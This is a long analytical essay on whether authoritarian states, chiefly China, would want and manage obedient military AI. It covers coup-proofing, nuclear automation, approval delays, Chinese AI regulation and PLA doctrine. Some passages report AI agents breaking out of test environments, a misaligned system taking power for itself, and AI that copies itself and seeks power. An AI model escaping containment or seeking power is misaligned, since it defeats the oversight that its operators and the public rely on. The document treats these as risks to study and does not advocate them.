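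Academic articles show that Chinese experts are worried, but their government may not follow their advice. Bresnick himself describes China as increasingly willing to take military risks at sea, in the air and in space, and reluctant to manage crises with the United States responsibly. If the prospect of an unwanted war has not made Beijing more careful with crewed ships and aircraft, it may not make Beijing more careful with drones.

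A leader may even want to give up some control. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) compares automated nuclear weapons to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so his opponent has to. Similarly, a government could threaten that its missiles will launch automatically if an enemy crosses a certain line. The loss of control would put some leaders off, but it is also what makes the threat frightening. Schwartz and Horowitz also argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. However, a system meant for this purpose has to be public, just as the driver has to be seen throwing away the wheel.

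### Why a ruler might prefer machines to soldiers

A dictator who remembers the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu might conclude that robots are safer than soldiers because robots do not mutiny. In December 1989, Romanian soldiers fired on protesters in the first days of an uprising and then changed sides. Three days later, a firing squad shot Ceaușescu, who had ruled the country for 24 years.

Horowitz makes this case in general terms. Autocrats distrust their populations and often their armed forces. To use a squadron of fighters today, they must rely on pilots who could in theory attack the regime. With remotely piloted or AI-enabled aircraft, a few loyalists could run a much larger force from regime-controlled command posts. Horowitz accepts that rulers who like to centralise military power may at first be unwilling to delegate any of it to machines, but he thinks distrust of their own people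 could eventually lead them to "an ever-larger embrace of AI."

Horowitz's argument starts from the same fear of a coup that leads rulers to coup-proof their armies, but it reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Military AI also offers the ruler a way round the trade-off Talmadge described, because he could have a capable force without a large corps of capable officers who might turn on him. Horowitz thinks the attraction may be especially strong in China. Many autocracies keep several armed organisations to balance one another, and central control of machines would undercut that balance. Leninist regimes like China's tend not to divide their forces this way, so they have less to give up by centralising.

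The same distrust could extend to nuclear launch, as the 2021 commission noted. Horowitz and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a regime that feared a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could keep control. Horowitz now gives at least as much weight to fear of foreign attack. A state that is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear strike has less reason to take risks with automation, and he expects North Korea or Pakistan to be more tempted than states with safer arsenals. He acknowledges that all this is theory, and there is very little evidence yet of what nuclear states will do.

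*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about civil servants. It argues that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not form independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. That condition matters because a ruler who replaces soldiers with machines to get obedience needs controllable AI even more than one who keeps the soldiers.

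A ruler's rivals can also take control of obedient machines and use them against him. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, helped lead a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. By most accounts, officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed. The readiness to disobey that had helped bring down Ceaușescu helped Gorbachev return to Moscow. Drones that accepted the two men's codes would probably have attacked the parliament.

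A ruler's choice may therefore depend on whom he fears. If he expects mass protests, he may want machines that will fire on protesters even if conscripts refuse. If he is more afraid of his security chief, he has reason to keep thousands of soldiers, because a plotter would have to win them over, whereas he could take control of an automated force by capturing its command post. The ruler could also combine the two approaches by keeping few people at the front and several loyalists at the centre who watch each other. Such an army might have hardly anyone who could refuse an order, even with a human in the loop for every strike.

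### Wanting control and having it

None of these motives makes a machine obey. Soviet leaders wanted safe nuclear reactors, but one exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 during a safety test. Officials had known for about three years that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power of reactors of that type, but had not properly warned the operators.

According to Ben Hayum's *Sovereign Agents*, published by CNAS, four leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) reported in the summer of 2026 that some of their agents had broken out of their test environments during cybersecurity trials. The companies had strong commercial reasons to keep the agents contained. The escapes are little evidence of how a drone with a narrow targeting program would behave, but they are a serious warning for an intelligence service that wants to send a hacking agent into foreign networks.

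Authoritarian governments may find it particularly hard to know how much control they have over their AI. Where superiors punish failure, an officer whose drones did not return when recalled during an exercise has a strong reason to leave that out of his report. Horowitz describes how people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and judge it soundly only with knowledge and experience. An army that hides its accidents would probably learn more slowly. Secrecy doesn't make careful engineering impossible, though. China operates a crewed space station, which it could not do if its engineers routinely concealed faults.

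Scott Veitch, a legal philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that authoritarian states will be unable to coerce autonomous AI and that the technology will make them less secure. Such states govern people largely through threats, but police cannot jail an AI agent or frighten it into a confession. Applying law to such a system, he writes, is like "reading a criminal law statute to a horse." The agent may also copy itself or move across a border, and it can at most imitate loyalty to the nation or the Party.

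Veitch is right that fear does much to keep officers in line but has no effect on software. But people control horses with training, reins and fences, and engineers have rough equivalents. They can train a model, limit the networks and weapons it can reach, and cut its power. A ruler doesn't need a drone to be loyal to the Party as long as it reliably follows his orders. He can also still threaten the engineers, though frightened engineers may hide bad test results. Veitch's argument is stronger for agents that can spread between computers by themselves, but he presents no tests of how often they would escape a state's control. Tests are also needed to establish whether Chinese developers can make their models obey, because a leader's wish for obedience doesn't show that they can.

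The ruler who relies most on machines may be the least able to notice when they fail. In an online discussion of the Forethought report *AI-enabled coups*, one reader pointed out that a person who seizes power through AI has to trust it, because he cannot easily use other people to keep it in check. That would make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. A dictator who had dismissed most of his officers would be in a similar position, because the officers who might have overthrown him might also have warned him that the drones were no longer following orders.

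### What obedience permits

An AI system can obey perfectly and still help its operator commit a crime. CNAS (2023) wrote that Beijing's use of AI tools to help fuel crimes against humanity against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang "already amounts to a catastrophe". In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published Chinese government documents describing a policing platform that, as far as anyone can tell, did what the police wanted. According to the documents, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps.

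More obedient AI could make repression easier. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. The state also has to avoid doing too much harm to the part of the population it recruits from. Both checks weaken if machines replace the police and soldiers. Making those machines more reliable would remove the kind of hesitation that led Romanian soldiers to stop shooting.

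Foreign adversaries might benefit from a rival's obedient weapons. A government that can recall its drones can keep a ceasefire, and one that can direct them precisely can spare a hospital. But a perfectly controllable drone would also destroy the hospital if ordered to.

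## The view that the difference lies in permitted actions

If the United States and China both build military AI that does what its operators intend, they could still use it very differently, because each state's operators choose what to order. On this view, any advantage goes to the state whose laws and commanders rule out fewer useful actions, and that state can gain it without losing control of its AI. The most developed versions of the argument come from writers who were considering a different contest, between people and AI systems that had escaped human control, so not all of their reasoning applies to rival states.

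### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, asked how much of the future people would control if they shared the world with AI that had goals of its own. If the AI starts with 1% of the world's resources and people have the rest, people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and people together should have 99% of the total.

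That calculation depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much. Christiano meant "flexible" influence, which its holders can later use for whatever they decide they want. He took the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor, who proved it only for some narrow kinds of game.

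The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof about board games such as Hex, where an extra stone on the board never hurts the player who owns it. If the player who moves second had a sure way to win, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use the same method, so both players would win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no sure way to win. The assumption requires only that an equally good option was open to both sides from the start. Neither side has to spy on the other, or wait and imitate it, which would leave the imitator always one move behind.

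Between two states, the assumption would favor the richer one. If the United States had 60% of the money, chips and skilled staff that it and China hold in total, and its AI obeyed, the United States could expect to keep about 60% of their combined influence whatever China did.

### How the assumption fails

Christiano offered the assumption for the sake of argument and listed 11 ways it could fail. For example, AI that serves people may be harder to build than AI that doesn't, and so may be weaker. People need food and clean air, so a hostile AI could start a pandemic and people could not retaliate in kind. It may be easier to persuade people to adopt some goals than others. Machines may cooperate with each other more easily than people do, and some competitors may accept risks that others refuse.

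Some of these differences shrink or disappear between two governments, since both have populations that can fall ill and both bear the burden of making their AI obey. The difference in recklessness applies to governments much better, as a small game with invented figures shows. Two states, A and B, are in a standoff, and A moves first. Either can escalate, which gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If neither escalates, each has an even chance of winning. A scores its own victory at 3, a victory for B at 2 and mutual ruin at 0. B also scores its own victory at 3, but it scores both defeat and mutual ruin at 0.

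If A waits, B will escalate, because a 60% chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and an even chance only 1.5. A can foresee this, so waiting is worth 1.2 to A (a 60% chance of 2), escalating first 1.8, and giving in 2. A therefore gives in, although it has the same weapons and odds as B and AI that obeys just as well.

A legal limit can have a similar effect on a state that isn't especially afraid of ruin. Suppose the quickest way into a rival's defence ministry runs through the network of a hospital in a neutral country. One state allows its intelligence service to use that route and the other does not. Both have a model that could do the job and would if ordered. Better alignment would make the second state's model follow orders more faithfully, but its officers still would not be allowed to order it to go through the hospital.

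How much a service loses by obeying the limit depends on its next-best route. It loses perhaps a few days if it can get in through a careless contractor instead, but the whole operation if the hospital was the only way in. A richer state can also absorb some of these losses. If the state with 60% of the resources has rules that make it four-fifths as effective per dollar as its rival, it has the equivalent of 48 units against the rival's 40, and could expect about 55% of the influence instead of 60%. A state with only a slight lead could fall behind under the same rules.

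Obedience may itself put an AI at a disadvantage. In comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that people make many mistakes about how to reach their own goals, and that an AI that defers to those mistakes will compete badly against one that doesn't. Christiano answered that he meant instructions closer to making money for the owner and keeping the owner in control of it, not narrow orders such as "Start a car company". Dai objected that Christiano seemed to rely on narrow orders when arguing that such an AI would be safe and on broad ones when arguing that it could compete.

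Military orders present the same difficulty. An officer can easily check whether an AI has copied the files he named. Supervising an AI ordered to keep the enemy's air defences offline by whatever means work would be much harder. A commander who gives broad orders gets more use out of a clever system, but knows less about which actions he has authorised. States may therefore differ in how open-ended their orders are, as well as in which actions they forbid.

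### Defenders who keep to the law

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people with a safe and capable AI might have to break laws or norms to stop a hostile one. He imagined that Google DeepMind builds an AI it can trust and that Meta, a year later, builds an equally capable one that nobody controls. To find such projects in time, DeepMind might have to break into every data centre in the world, including those in secret military laboratories. To protect armed drones and the power grid, it would need armies and electricity companies to give its AI complete access to their computers. Byrnes doubted that DeepMind's managers would approve the break-ins, or that generals would grant that access quickly.

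He also doubted that intelligence alone would remove the delays. He noted that scientists had apparently designed a working covid-19 vaccine in a day, but that this had not helped much because societies were slow to organise a response.

Defenders could lawfully watch for new pathogens, repair their own software, and offer other developers a safe design so that fewer of them build a dangerous one. A year's head start might allow them to put much of this in place. Whether these measures would be enough depends on how much easier attack is than defence. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* recommends several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. But it concludes that the balance remains uncertain and that a threat to humanity's survival could persist even after engineers solve alignment.

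Byrnes's example exaggerates the problem for a government. A company that broke into foreign data centres would be committing a crime, but intelligence services break into them as part of their work, usually with their government's approval. Two rival states probably differ much less in what they permit than a law-abiding company and a runaway AI do. They are more likely to differ in who must approve a break-in and how long approval takes.

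### A hundred actions and four reviewers

The delay caused by requiring approval is easy to calculate in a simple case with invented figures. Two states run the same model, and each wants it to carry out 100 actions on foreign networks, such as disabling a server or copying a database. The model can complete all of them in minutes. One state lets it proceed at once. The other requires a reviewer to spend six hours checking each action first, and it has four reviewers working in shifts around the clock.

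Reviewing one hundred actions at six hours each takes 600 hours. Four reviewers working around the clock need 150 hours, so the state finishes six days and six hours after its rival. If each reviewer worked only eight hours a day, the reviews would take almost 19 days.

Some actions wait much less than the average. The reviewers approve the first four after six hours and 16 by the end of the first day, so a state that puts its most urgent targets first loses less than the total suggests. Eight reviewers would cut the delay to 78 hours. If each review could cover 10 similar actions, the state would need only 10 reviews, which four people could finish in 18 hours. There would still be a human in the loop, but each reviewer would be approving a plan and would probably look less closely at any single target.

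An approval rule that is a small burden with today's AI could become a very large one as models grow more capable, even if the rule stays the same. If the model could find 10,000 useful actions instead of 100, the same four reviewers would need 15,000 hours in total, or more than 20 months. The state would then have to hire hundreds of reviewers, leave most of the opportunities unused, or let the model act without approval in some cases.

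### When the delay matters

Even six hours may be too long in a counter-attack. An intruder who is damaging a country's power grid might control his software from servers in several other countries. Disabling those servers would be an action on a foreign network, so a reviewer would have to approve it, and the intruder could move to new servers in the meantime. Delay also limits pre-emption. If a government learns that a missile attack will begin in 24 hours, it can disable at most 16 of the 100 computers involved before the launch.

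Officials could do some of this reviewing in advance by approving a list of targets in peacetime and letting the model act on it once an attack begins. But software updates and new equipment will make some entries outdated, and a list drawn up for one war may not suit another.

Well before today's AI, the Pentagon was considering knocking out parts of an adversary's network overseas before an attack, according to a report that security expert Bruce Schneier discussed in *Cyber-Offence is the New Cyber-Defense*. Schneier called the plan "beyond stupid". Officials were reluctant to use such tools until they had settled questions of international law and technical feasibility. A rival that ignored international law could skip the legal question, but it would still have to find out whether its tools worked.

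Delay matters much less in slow espionage. An intelligence service that plans to read a ministry's email for two years can usually wait a week to start. Even a fast operation, such as the AI-run spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, doesn't need to begin on a particular day.

The approval rule in the example does not delay patching. A state that uses the model to find and repair faults in its own military networks takes no action on foreign ones, so it can start as soon as its rival does. The contest also differs from the one Christiano described, in which both sides have similar moves. In *An AI defense offense symmetry thesis*, the defender has some time to build defences before the attacker responds to them. A state that used that time well would have fewer intruders to pursue on foreign networks, and so less need for quick approvals.

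Defence at home can still require permission, because private companies own many of the computers that a country depends on. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a court's approval before it removed hackers' tools from hundreds of American email servers whose owners had not removed them. A government that can enter any company's network by decree would avoid that step, but an intruder or a disloyal officer might use its officials' access to all those networks.

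### Limits that an order can lift

A government can drop an approval rule in a crisis, but it cannot make an unreliable AI reliable by order. This is probably the best reason not to give too much weight to differences between peacetime rules. In the Second World War, the US Navy changed its rules much faster than it fixed its torpedoes. The United States had accepted treaty rules against sinking merchant ships without first getting their crews to safety. Within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. But its main submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, ran too deep, and its detonators often fired early or not at all, so submarines often failed to sink the ships they were now allowed to attack. The Navy did not finish correcting these faults until late 1943, almost two years after the order.

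Limits on AI vary in how quickly a state could remove them. A president could suspend a rule on human approval in minutes. A supplier's contract terms would take longer, because the government would have to negotiate, compel the company or find another supplier. Engineers can often train refusals out of a model if they have its parameters, though they would need to test the result. If the model mistakes friendly ships for enemy ones, engineers have to find out why before they can fix it, and permitting the model to do more only gives it more chances to make the mistake.

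A state that counts on lifting its limits later may start at a disadvantage. Its crews will have had little practice with weapons that act alone, and its hackers may not have gained access in advance to the networks they are now allowed to attack. The rival could win a short war before the state caught up. The state would also be removing human checks when it knew least about how its AI would behave.

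Broad permission can also hurt the state that grants it. In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired a torpedo that circled back and sank it, killing 78 of its crew. Suppose the model in the example picks the wrong target in two cases out of 100, and both mistakes would disable computers in a neutral country. If the reviewers catch both, their state finishes 150 hours late without harming anyone by mistake. The rival finishes first but has attacked a neutral country twice. At the same error rate, it would make 200 such attacks in 10,000 actions.

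That comparison depends on the error rate. If AI made two mistakes in every 100 actions, many commanders would accept a delay to avoid them. At one mistake in 100,000, nearly every action the reviewers delayed would be correct. As AI obeys more reliably, the military case for checking each action weakens, and a state that keeps the checks for legal or moral reasons gives up more.

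## Whether China's AI safety rules bind the army and the security services

Hardly any of China's published AI rules apply to the PLA. Most govern companies that offer AI to the public, and the broader laws on networks and data leave military matters to the Central Military Commission. The Commission may have strict rules of its own, but it has published very little about them. China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States, and advisers to its regulators write openly about machines that could escape human control, but neither fact shows that the PLA works under tighter limits than the Pentagon.

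### Rules for public services

China's main regulation on generative AI is the Interim Measures of July 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued them with six other government bodies. Article 2 applies them to services for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The exemption depends on who the users are, so it can cover the army without mentioning weapons. A bank that uses a model to summarise its own files is exempt, and so is a military staff that uses one to compare battle plans.

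Companies that do serve the public must keep their models' output in line with "socialist core values", as Ball and Hackemann (2026) explain in *Position*, a paper on how governments can use AI training methods for censorship. If a service could shape public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654 from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out how to test such a service. It took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates socialist core values, for example by calling for the overthrow of the socialist system or harming the national image, and nine concern discrimination. Most of the others are commercial offences or violations of people's rights, such as defamation.

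A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must answer, and testers draw at least 300 from each set. Of the questions drawn, the model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden ones and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass simply by making the model refuse anything political.

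In practice the regulator reportedly demands much larger sets. Ball and Hackemann cite 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

The method predates GB/T 45654, which is based on TC260-003, a technical document published in February 2024 by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. CSET's translation of that document already has sections on a keyword library and on banks of test and refusal questions. The document was also meant for service providers who assess their own safety, according to the scope clause in the copy of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* held in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

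The 2025 standard defines a generative AI service as one for the public, so it does not apply to a model that the PLA runs for its own officers. It is also recommended rather than mandatory, as the T in its number indicates. It still has practical force because it supports the registration of new services, but CSET, which translated the standard, thought it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were.

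### Speech and command

Rules that protect the Party from what an AI writes are different from rules that keep a machine under human command. The standard's 31 risks all concern the content of training data or answers, and none covers a system that ignores an order to stop. The closest are two entries on inaccurate or useless content in sensitive settings, which include the automatic control of equipment. A chatbot could pass every political test and still delete files without permission, and the tests would not apply to a targeting program that produces no text.

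China's guidance on human command of AI is advisory. TC260 released an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Two organisations under the internet regulator led the work, with contributions from Alibaba, Huawei, universities and laboratories, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). An appendix to the second version puts loss of control first among its principles for trustworthy AI. It recommends a system of human control at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". The framework also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

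Its drafters also considered how people might lose control of AI. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state-run China Daily, quotes a passage in which AI, after a sudden leap in intelligence, might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power, with the risk of its "vying with humanity for control". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* mentions recommendations for kill switches, logs of system activity, and the ability to return to an earlier version of a model. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

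Nothing in the framework obliges an army to follow this advice, although an army could use nearly all of it. A drone squadron, for example, needs a kill switch at least as much as a chatbot does. The official announcement, which Geopolitechs translated, calls the second version a technical document. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* notes that the first version applies mainly to the private sector and not to the government. The second version warns that terrorists or extremists could learn to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but this warning does not limit China's own arsenal.

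Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese literature of losing control of an AI. It distinguishes between a system that no longer works according to its rules or people's wishes and one that people can no longer operate and manage. For example, a drone swarm that attacks the wrong ships is not doing what its commander wants, but the commander may still be able to recall it. A binding rule on military AI would have to specify which of these failures it covered.

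Sheehan and Singer think the framework was aimed mainly at Chinese agencies and developers, which makes it more likely to reflect real concern than diplomacy. They also observe that an AI outside human control would be outside the Party's control. That fits the argument that authoritarian governments want machines that obey. So far, however, China has made binding AI rules mainly because of politically sensitive content, and its rules on human command remain mostly advice. Beijing could turn that advice into standards fairly quickly, as it did with earlier guidance on labelling AI-generated content. But if the new standards also covered only public services, they would still not apply to the PLA.

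### Where the Central Military Commission takes over

The Cybersecurity Law reaches much further than the rules for chatbots because it covers many kinds of networks, including those of government offices. The National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) combines the original 2016 law with amendments passed in October 2025. The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026, as Zhang (2026) reported in *China*, a note for the Law Library of Congress.

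The amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law added Article 20, on AI. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (Jin, 2026), a Chinese news report on the change, gives its wording. The article commits the state to support research on AI theory and algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, monitor risks more closely and strengthen safety supervision. These are aims for government policy, and the article contains no test that an AI system has to pass.

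A clause in the 2016 law leaves the protection of military networks to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, and the amendments did not remove it. The clause could reasonably be read as covering AI that runs on those networks, but it does not mention AI and predates concern about large language models. The Data Security Law of 2021 has a similar clause for military data, which would presumably include the images an army uses to train a targeting program.

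The PLA still has rules to follow despite these clauses. China's Legislation Law gives the Commission power to make regulations for the armed forces, though it seldom publishes them in full. The State Council, China's cabinet, can also issue rules jointly with the Commission that cover both soldiers and civilians, as it did in 2023 with a regulation on drone flights. The Commission did not join in issuing the Interim Measures on generative AI a few weeks later.

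The military clauses do not cover the civilian security services. The Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security belong to the State Council, and the Cybersecurity Law applies to state bodies as well as companies. Networks that hold state secrets must also meet secrecy rules. But if a state body neglects its duties under the law, the usual remedy is for its superiors to order a correction and discipline the officials responsible. A security ministry's superiors are the national leaders who depend on its work.

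Privacy law gives people little more protection from these ministries. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers state bodies, but it lets them collect data without telling the people concerned if notice would obstruct official duties. The Interim Measures, which the Ministry of Public Security helped issue, do not apply to generative AI that the police use only internally. The People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force that deals with riots, counts as part of the military because the Central Military Commission has commanded it since 2018.

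Officials can also restrict AI in government offices without passing a law. Early in 2026, many people in China installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read a user's files and send messages for them. The industry ministry warned in February that a badly configured copy could expose its user to cyberattacks and data leaks. In March, according to press reports, government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, told staff not to install it on office computers. This restriction was real, but it was apparently meant to prevent leaks, so it is little evidence of how an intelligence service would treat its own hacking agent, which it would run on separate machines to collect other people's secrets.

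### What the PLA has published

The PLA has its own technical standards, the GJB series, separate from the civilian GB standards. It also has a general regulation on equipment testing, which Xi signed and which took effect in February 2022. According to the official summary, new equipment goes through performance tests and operational trials, and the PLA assesses it again once it is in service. Assessment in service is particularly useful for AI, which may meet conditions its training did not cover. But the summary gives no limit on how many mistakes an autonomous weapon may make.

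Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, found no public PLA policy on the ethics of military AI. PLA researchers rarely recommend one openly, since the Party sets policy and the army's plans for new technology are state secrets. A researcher worried about who will be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistakes may instead summarise Western scholars with the same worry. Such articles show foreign readers that PLA researchers are discussing the question, but not how PLA commanders have answered it.

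Some of the concerns Metcalf found are familiar in any army. In 2019, specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science asked who would be accountable if an AI weapon destroyed a civilian target by mistake. They also listed the possibility of a superintelligence enslaving humanity. Metcalf noticed that none of the writers he studied mentioned the Party when discussing AI ethics, although the PLA treats military ethics in general as a political matter under the Party's guidance. Most ended up focusing on the practical problem of controlling an autonomous system.

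Metcalf also writes that an operator handing control of a lethal weapon to AI is "unacceptable in current PLA doctrine." A written order to that effect would be one of the most important limits on Chinese military AI, but he does not cite one. His article is four years old, and the PLA could have issued or changed such an order since then.

China has said more at the United Nations. In a December 2021 paper for a conference on conventional weapons, it called on countries to ensure that new weapons comply with international humanitarian law, and to observe "national or regional ethical norms" when developing and using them. Without a published PLA policy, outsiders cannot check whether a Chinese weapon meets the norms that are supposed to apply to it.

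In 2023 the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission did join nine civilian bodies in issuing trial measures on research ethics review. The measures require an additional review by experts before researchers develop highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health. On a plain reading, this could cover autonomous weapons. How military laboratories apply the measures is not public, and a review before development would not, in any case, replace orders on when to fire.

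### Europe also exempts its armies

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, one of the most extensive AI laws, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company operates them. It therefore does not cover a French autonomous military drone or a German intelligence agency's translation model, just as the Interim Measures do not cover a Chinese military drone. The preamble's main reasons for the exemption are that each member state remains responsible for its own national security and that international law is a more suitable framework for weapons.

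The European exemption is narrower in some respects. It depends on a system's purpose, so a product sold for both military and civilian use has to comply, and an army program that the police later adopt comes under the Act. The Act also covers ordinary policing and restricts uses such as live facial recognition in public places. China's Interim Measures, by contrast, exempt a police force's internal model because the public does not use it.

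American guidance on federal agencies' use of AI likewise excludes national security systems. Governments mostly discuss military AI in other forums. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes growing attention to it in the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and a separate series of summits on responsible military AI.

A military exemption in a civilian law is therefore poor evidence that an army has no limits, since the same reasoning would count against France and Germany. The rules each army has instead matter more. When Michael said that Directive 3000.09 needed updating, anyone could read the directive and see what was at stake. A Chinese official could propose the same change to an unpublished order without attracting attention abroad.

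### Civilian rules inside military models

The civilian rules may still affect the PLA through the models it buys. DeepSeek, whose models appear in many PLA tenders, helped draft the 2025 standard. So did Beihang University, which filed the patent on using DeepSeek to direct drone swarms. A developer offering a chatbot to the Chinese public must prepare its model for the tests, and a military customer that uses the same model gets some of the effects of that preparation.

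The public service's filters don't come with the model, but the standard applies its 90% pass rate to the model's answers before any further processing, so a developer who follows it cannot rely on filters alone. The standard also requires developers to clean the training data. Testers check at least 4,000 items of each type by hand, and at least 96% must be free of illegal or harmful information.

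Most of this is of little use to a commander, whatever side effects the political training may have on the model's other behaviour. Some of the technical requirements are more useful. Developers must audit their code for security faults, regularly inspect their models for backdoors and deal with any they find. These inspections are imperfect, but they would be of some help to an army that fears a hidden trigger.

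The second version of the framework recommends that developers exclude sensitive data about missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training, which could make a civilian model weaker in military use. But developers don't have to follow this advice, and the PLA has plenty of missile data it could use to train the model further.

Further training also weakens whatever assurance the civilian tests provided. A public provider is supposed to assess its model again after an important update. Engineers who retrain an open-weight model for a command post have no such obligation to the internet regulator, and the retrained model may behave quite differently from the one that passed. The framework recognizes a related danger, that a defect in an open-source model can spread to everything people build on it. Sheehan and Singer found the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it only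 recommends strengthening the assessment of such flaws. If a widely used Chinese model had such a flaw, the PLA could copy it into many systems before its own testers noticed.

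## Whether Party control of the army holds machines back or invites them in

Chinese officers learn early Mao Zedong's 1938 principle that the Party commands the gun and the gun must never command the Party. Today it means that only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA. Because the PLA has published no policy on military AI, this principle is the closest thing outsiders have to a rule on how much a machine may decide. Analysts draw opposite conclusions from it. Some think a Party that insists on absolute control of its army will allow machines very little freedom. Others think a leader who distrusts his generals will want machines to do more of their work.

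### Squaring the circle

Metcalf argued in 2022 that Party control would hold back the PLA's use of autonomous weapons, because such a weapon acts for a time without anyone's guidance, including the Party's. He called the PLA's attempt to benefit from autonomy while giving the Party absolute control "squaring the circle". He expected that in the near future the PLA would use AI to improve its existing weapons rather than field fully autonomous ones.

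Metcalf's evidence is weaker than his argument, because the PLA writers he studied gave other reasons for human control. In a 2021 *PLA Daily* column, Liang predicted that unmanned systems would eventually do nearly all the fighting. Another writer, Hong, replied that people must keep the "right to fire", citing the laws of war and the civilians killed by American drones, and that more intelligent weapons would need better commanders. Scientists at the National University of Defense Technology argued the same year that the best weapon combines a person's judgement with a machine's speed, a view many Pentagon officials would accept. Metcalf himself made the link between human control and Party control. He may well be right, since Chinese authors could have thought the Party's role too obvious to mention.

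Metcalf also expected the Party's demand for control to limit autonomous weapons only until engineers could meet it. Once the PLA could control the weapons to its satisfaction, he wrote, it would be surprising if it did not adopt them, whatever China had said in public.

The principle of Party control may never have limited some weapons much, because it concerns who gives the orders, and a weapon can act alone while carrying one out. An anti-ship missile is still considered under the Party's command even though its crew cannot call it back. A drone that chooses among enemy ships inside an area the Commission has approved is arguably similar. But an AI that decided which island to attack would be doing the Commission's job. The principle therefore probably restricts AI more at headquarters than at the front, the opposite of what people who worry about killer drones would want.

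### A commander for practice wars

A PLA college has built the kind of machine the principle seems to rule out, for use in simulations. Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* (2024) that engineers led by Jia Chenxing, at the Joint Operations College of the National Defence University in Shijiazhuang, gave an AI supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. They modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, ways of thinking, personalities and flaws, and confined it to the laboratory.

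Chen wrote that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. He cited only the principle that the Party commands the gun, so the ban may be an inference from that principle rather than a written rule about AI. He also reported that the PLA was giving drones and robotic dogs at the front more freedom to move and fire, while people at headquarters kept command authority. This fits the idea that the Party guards the top of the chain of command more closely than the bottom.

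The headline's word "cage" makes the experiment sound more cautious than it was. Any army would test an artificial commander in simulation first, and an order could move it into real use. Simulations may also be preparation for machine command. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, explains that simulations can train a force with no experience of war and produce data for an eventual "command brain". She writes that PLA researchers regard AI-enabled command and control as the next stage of development, though a distant one.

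### The commander's final authority

The largest body of evidence on what the PLA tells its own officers comes from Jaehwan Lim's *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). Lim searched more than 145,000 articles that the *PLA Daily* published between January 2018 and June 2026, and found about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. Of these, 45 articles from 2018 and 153 from 2025 explicitly stated that the human commander keeps final authority over operations that use AI.

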